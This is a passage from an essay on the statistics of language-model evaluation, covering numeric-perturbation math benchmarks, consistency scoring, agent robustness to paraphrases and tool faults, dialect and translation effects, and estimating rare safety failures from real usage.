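Other tests change the numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into templates for generating many versions of each. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they claim that scores vary when names and values change, fall when the numbers change, and drop by up to 65% when irrelevant facts are added. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the study to argue for applying basic statistics before drawing conclusions from such differences. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested several newer models on the same templates, and all of them still did worse than on GSM8K.

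Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the method in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. A language model writes the solution of each problem as a formula, proposes new small numbers and lists the words to change. Ordinary code then makes the changes and recalculates the answer. For example, a problem about selling 48 clips in April and half as many in May becomes one about 30 clips and a fifth as many, which changes the answer from 72 to 36.

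The reported drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K are all measured from a baseline of 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, because the test used only problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly in their original form. The other two models had got many of the original problems wrong, so their baselines should have been lower.

| Model | All original GSM8K problems | Problems with new numbers | Reported drop |
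|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma4 | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

The published counts imply that, of the 1,885 original problems GPT-OSS solved, Gemma4 solved between 80% and 86% and DeepSeek-R1 between 82% and 88%. If the problems that Barker and colleagues kept are typical of these, the real drops are 6 to 12 points for Gemma4 and 1 to 7 for DeepSeek-R1. They may not be typical, because only 39% passed the automatic checks. On MAWPS, a set of simpler problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on all the originals and 96.6% on the changed ones, yet the paper reports a drop of 3.4 points.

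Even GPT-OSS's drop is partly due to selection. Suppose a model always solves 90% of problems and solves the other 10% half the time. If it retried only the problems it got right the first time, it would solve 97.4% of them, a drop of 2.6 points with no change to the numbers in the problems.

Requiring a model to solve every version of a problem also exaggerates the effect. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each version, gets all five versions of a problem right only 59% of the time. In *VAR-MATH* (2025), Skywork-OR1, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.9% on a set of competition problems. On variants of those problems, it scored 57.0% by a strict measure of consistency and 72.0% by a looser one, so most of the apparent loss came from the stricter scoring. Qwen2.5-MATH, a model of the same size, fell from 36.9% to 22.7% even by the looser measure, so it had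 trouble with the new versions.

### Whether an edit tests shift or consistency

Rewording a question keeps its correct answer, and changing its numbers changes the answer by a known rule. In both cases the full text still determines the label, so p(y | x) stays the same and the edited questions can form a covariate shift. This can fail if x is the model's internal representation and that representation loses part of the text, as with the omitted variables discussed earlier. To predict accuracy in use, the test must also contain each kind of edited question about as often as real users ask it. A test built from GPT-4o mini's paraphrases measures accuracy on that model's wordings, and people may write quite differently.

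Replacing the numbers in a test problem with others of about the same size may not be a shift, because it gives a fresh sample of the same kind of problem. If a model does worse on the new version because it had memorised the original, its original score was too high, and the new score is a better estimate of its ordinary accuracy. Using larger numbers would be a covariate shift towards harder inputs. Some edits in *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) change the logic of the solution, so a lower score may only mean that the new problems are harder.

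Consistency needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because changing the problems can turn many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right while leaving the total correct almost unchanged. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) sorts pairs of original and changed problems by whether the model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows results for two invented models on 1,000 pairs.

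| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 780 | 700 |
| Right only on the original | 20 | 100 |
| Right only on the changed version | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong on both versions | 200 | 120 |
| Accuracy on originals | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on changed versions | 78% | 78% |

Both models lose 2 points. For A, the 95% interval around that loss is about ±0.9 points, so the loss is probably real. For B, it is about ±2.6 points, so the loss could be chance, but B's results on any single problem are much harder to predict. To check whether the edits caused this unpredictability, a tester can also give B the original problems twice. If 18% of its results change between identical runs, the new wording or numbers didn't cause the changes.

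### Agents with faulty tools and reworded instructions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) included such repeated runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

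They ran every task five times under normal conditions. They then measured robustness to three kinds of change:

- five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o to look like hurried typing by real users;
- tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors;
- new formats, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" or a renamed data field.

Each robustness score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and format changes. Scores for paraphrases varied much more between models, and the latest models generally did somewhat better than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with superficial changes in wording.

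The fault test was milder than its name suggests. The program injects a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, the agent has an 81% chance of seeing no faults, compared with 11% without the retries. Even an agent that gave up at the first error would therefore keep about 81% of its accuracy.

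The format test has a similar limit. It gives the agent the new names when it renames a tool's inputs, so it doesn't cover undocumented updates. High scores on these two tests show that agents handle rare faults and documented changes.

Paraphrasing can also change how difficult a question is. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase of it mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Other paraphrases may have lost details and become harder, which would lower the agent's score.

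Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it downwards. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs with either wording. With 130 independent runs in each condition (26 tasks, five runs each), its measured ratio would vary by about 0.10 by chance. Because the cap lowers any ratio above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the agent's average score would be 0.96 even though wording has no effect on it. Reporting both accuracies avoids this bias and also shows whether an agent with a high ratio had low accuracy to begin with. Running each task five times can't make up for having only 26 tasks. At 60% accuracy, the 95% interval for accuracy on similar airline tasks is about ±19 points.

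Rabanser and colleagues set the randomness of the models' outputs to zero where they could, but results still varied between repeated runs. They scored the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low to modest for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Part of the apparent sensitivity to paraphrasing may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

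Agents also rated their confidence after each task. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate than older models' was. On GAIA, however, recent models' ratings were not noticeably better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. An operator who sends low-confidence cases to a person would still miss many failures.

### Accuracy by language, dialect and user group

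LENS compares places, but it can't show how accuracy varies by language or dialect. Seegmiller and Preum kept only conversations that WildChat labels as English, though one of their examples from Paris is in French. They suggest that English dialects explain part of the difference between places, but they didn't measure dialect. People in different places also ask about different things. Two of the published examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college football.

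To separate wording from content, a tester can collect real prompts from speakers of a dialect and ask people who know both varieties to rewrite them in standard English without changing the request. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of prompts from speakers of standard English, 70% of prompts in the dialect and 77% of those same dialect prompts after rewriting. Wording then accounts for 7 points of the 10-point gap, and differences in what people ask for account for the other 3. Training on more dialect text might reduce the gap due to wording but probably not the gap due to content.

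Testers usually compare a model's performance across languages by translating a benchmark, and each translation error then looks like an error by the model. If 5% of the translated questions no longer have a correct answer, a model that understands both languages equally well can appear up to 5 percentage points worse in the second. Native speakers should check a sample of the translated questions. If a language model grades the answers, testers also have to compare its grades with human grades in each language, because it may be less reliable in some of them.

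A model's measured success rate depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each prompt or to each user. Suppose 10% of users send 70% of the prompts, and the model succeeds on 90% of their prompts and 60% of everyone else's. It then succeeds on 81% of all prompts, but the average success rate per user is 63%. A random sample of prompts estimates the first figure, while sampling users and then one prompt from each estimates the second. An operator who wants to know how well the model works for the average user needs the second figure too.

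### Safety tests drawn from real usage

Safety testers often write prompts to provoke a particular failure. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in use. Suppose 1% of real prompts ask about medicine doses, and a model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of these and 0.1% of all others. Its failure rate in use is about 0.15%, but it would be 2.55% on a test set in which half the prompts ask about doses.

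Drawing the test from real conversations solves this if the sample is random, but detecting rare failures takes many prompts. When a test of n independent prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand prompts without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts a day. On the 26 airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that severe violations were rare and that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. But a severe failure that never occurred in 130 independent runs could still have a rate of about 2%.

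The tester can learn more about risky topics from the same number of prompts by sampling those topics more heavily and correcting for this with importance weights. With 500 prompts about doses and 500 about everything else, the weights would be 0.02 and 1.98. The estimate for doses becomes much more precise, and the estimate for everything else somewhat less so. As in the search for hidden groups, the tester must define the topics without using the model's failures.

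A collection of real conversations may not be a fair sample. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers read their prompts, which may have put off people with sensitive questions. The version that Seegmiller and Preum used also leaves out conversations marked as toxic. That is reasonable for a test of helpfulness, but it removes many of the prompts that a safety test needs. Testers who write their own prompts can check them with the origin classifier from the section on unlabelled data. If the classifier easily separates them from a fresh sample of real prompts, the test probably lacks some of what users send.

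Long conversations are harder to reuse, because each message from the user depends on the model's previous answer. If a new model asks a question where the old one gave advice, the recorded next message no longer fits. LENS avoids this problem by using only first messages. τ-bench avoids it by simulating the customer, which makes the simulator's behaviour part of the target. A tester can also cut a real conversation at a random point, let the new model write the next answer and judge only that. This tests the model on real contexts, but not on the situations its own answers would lead to. For an agent with access to bookings or files, the serious mistakes may occur in those situations.
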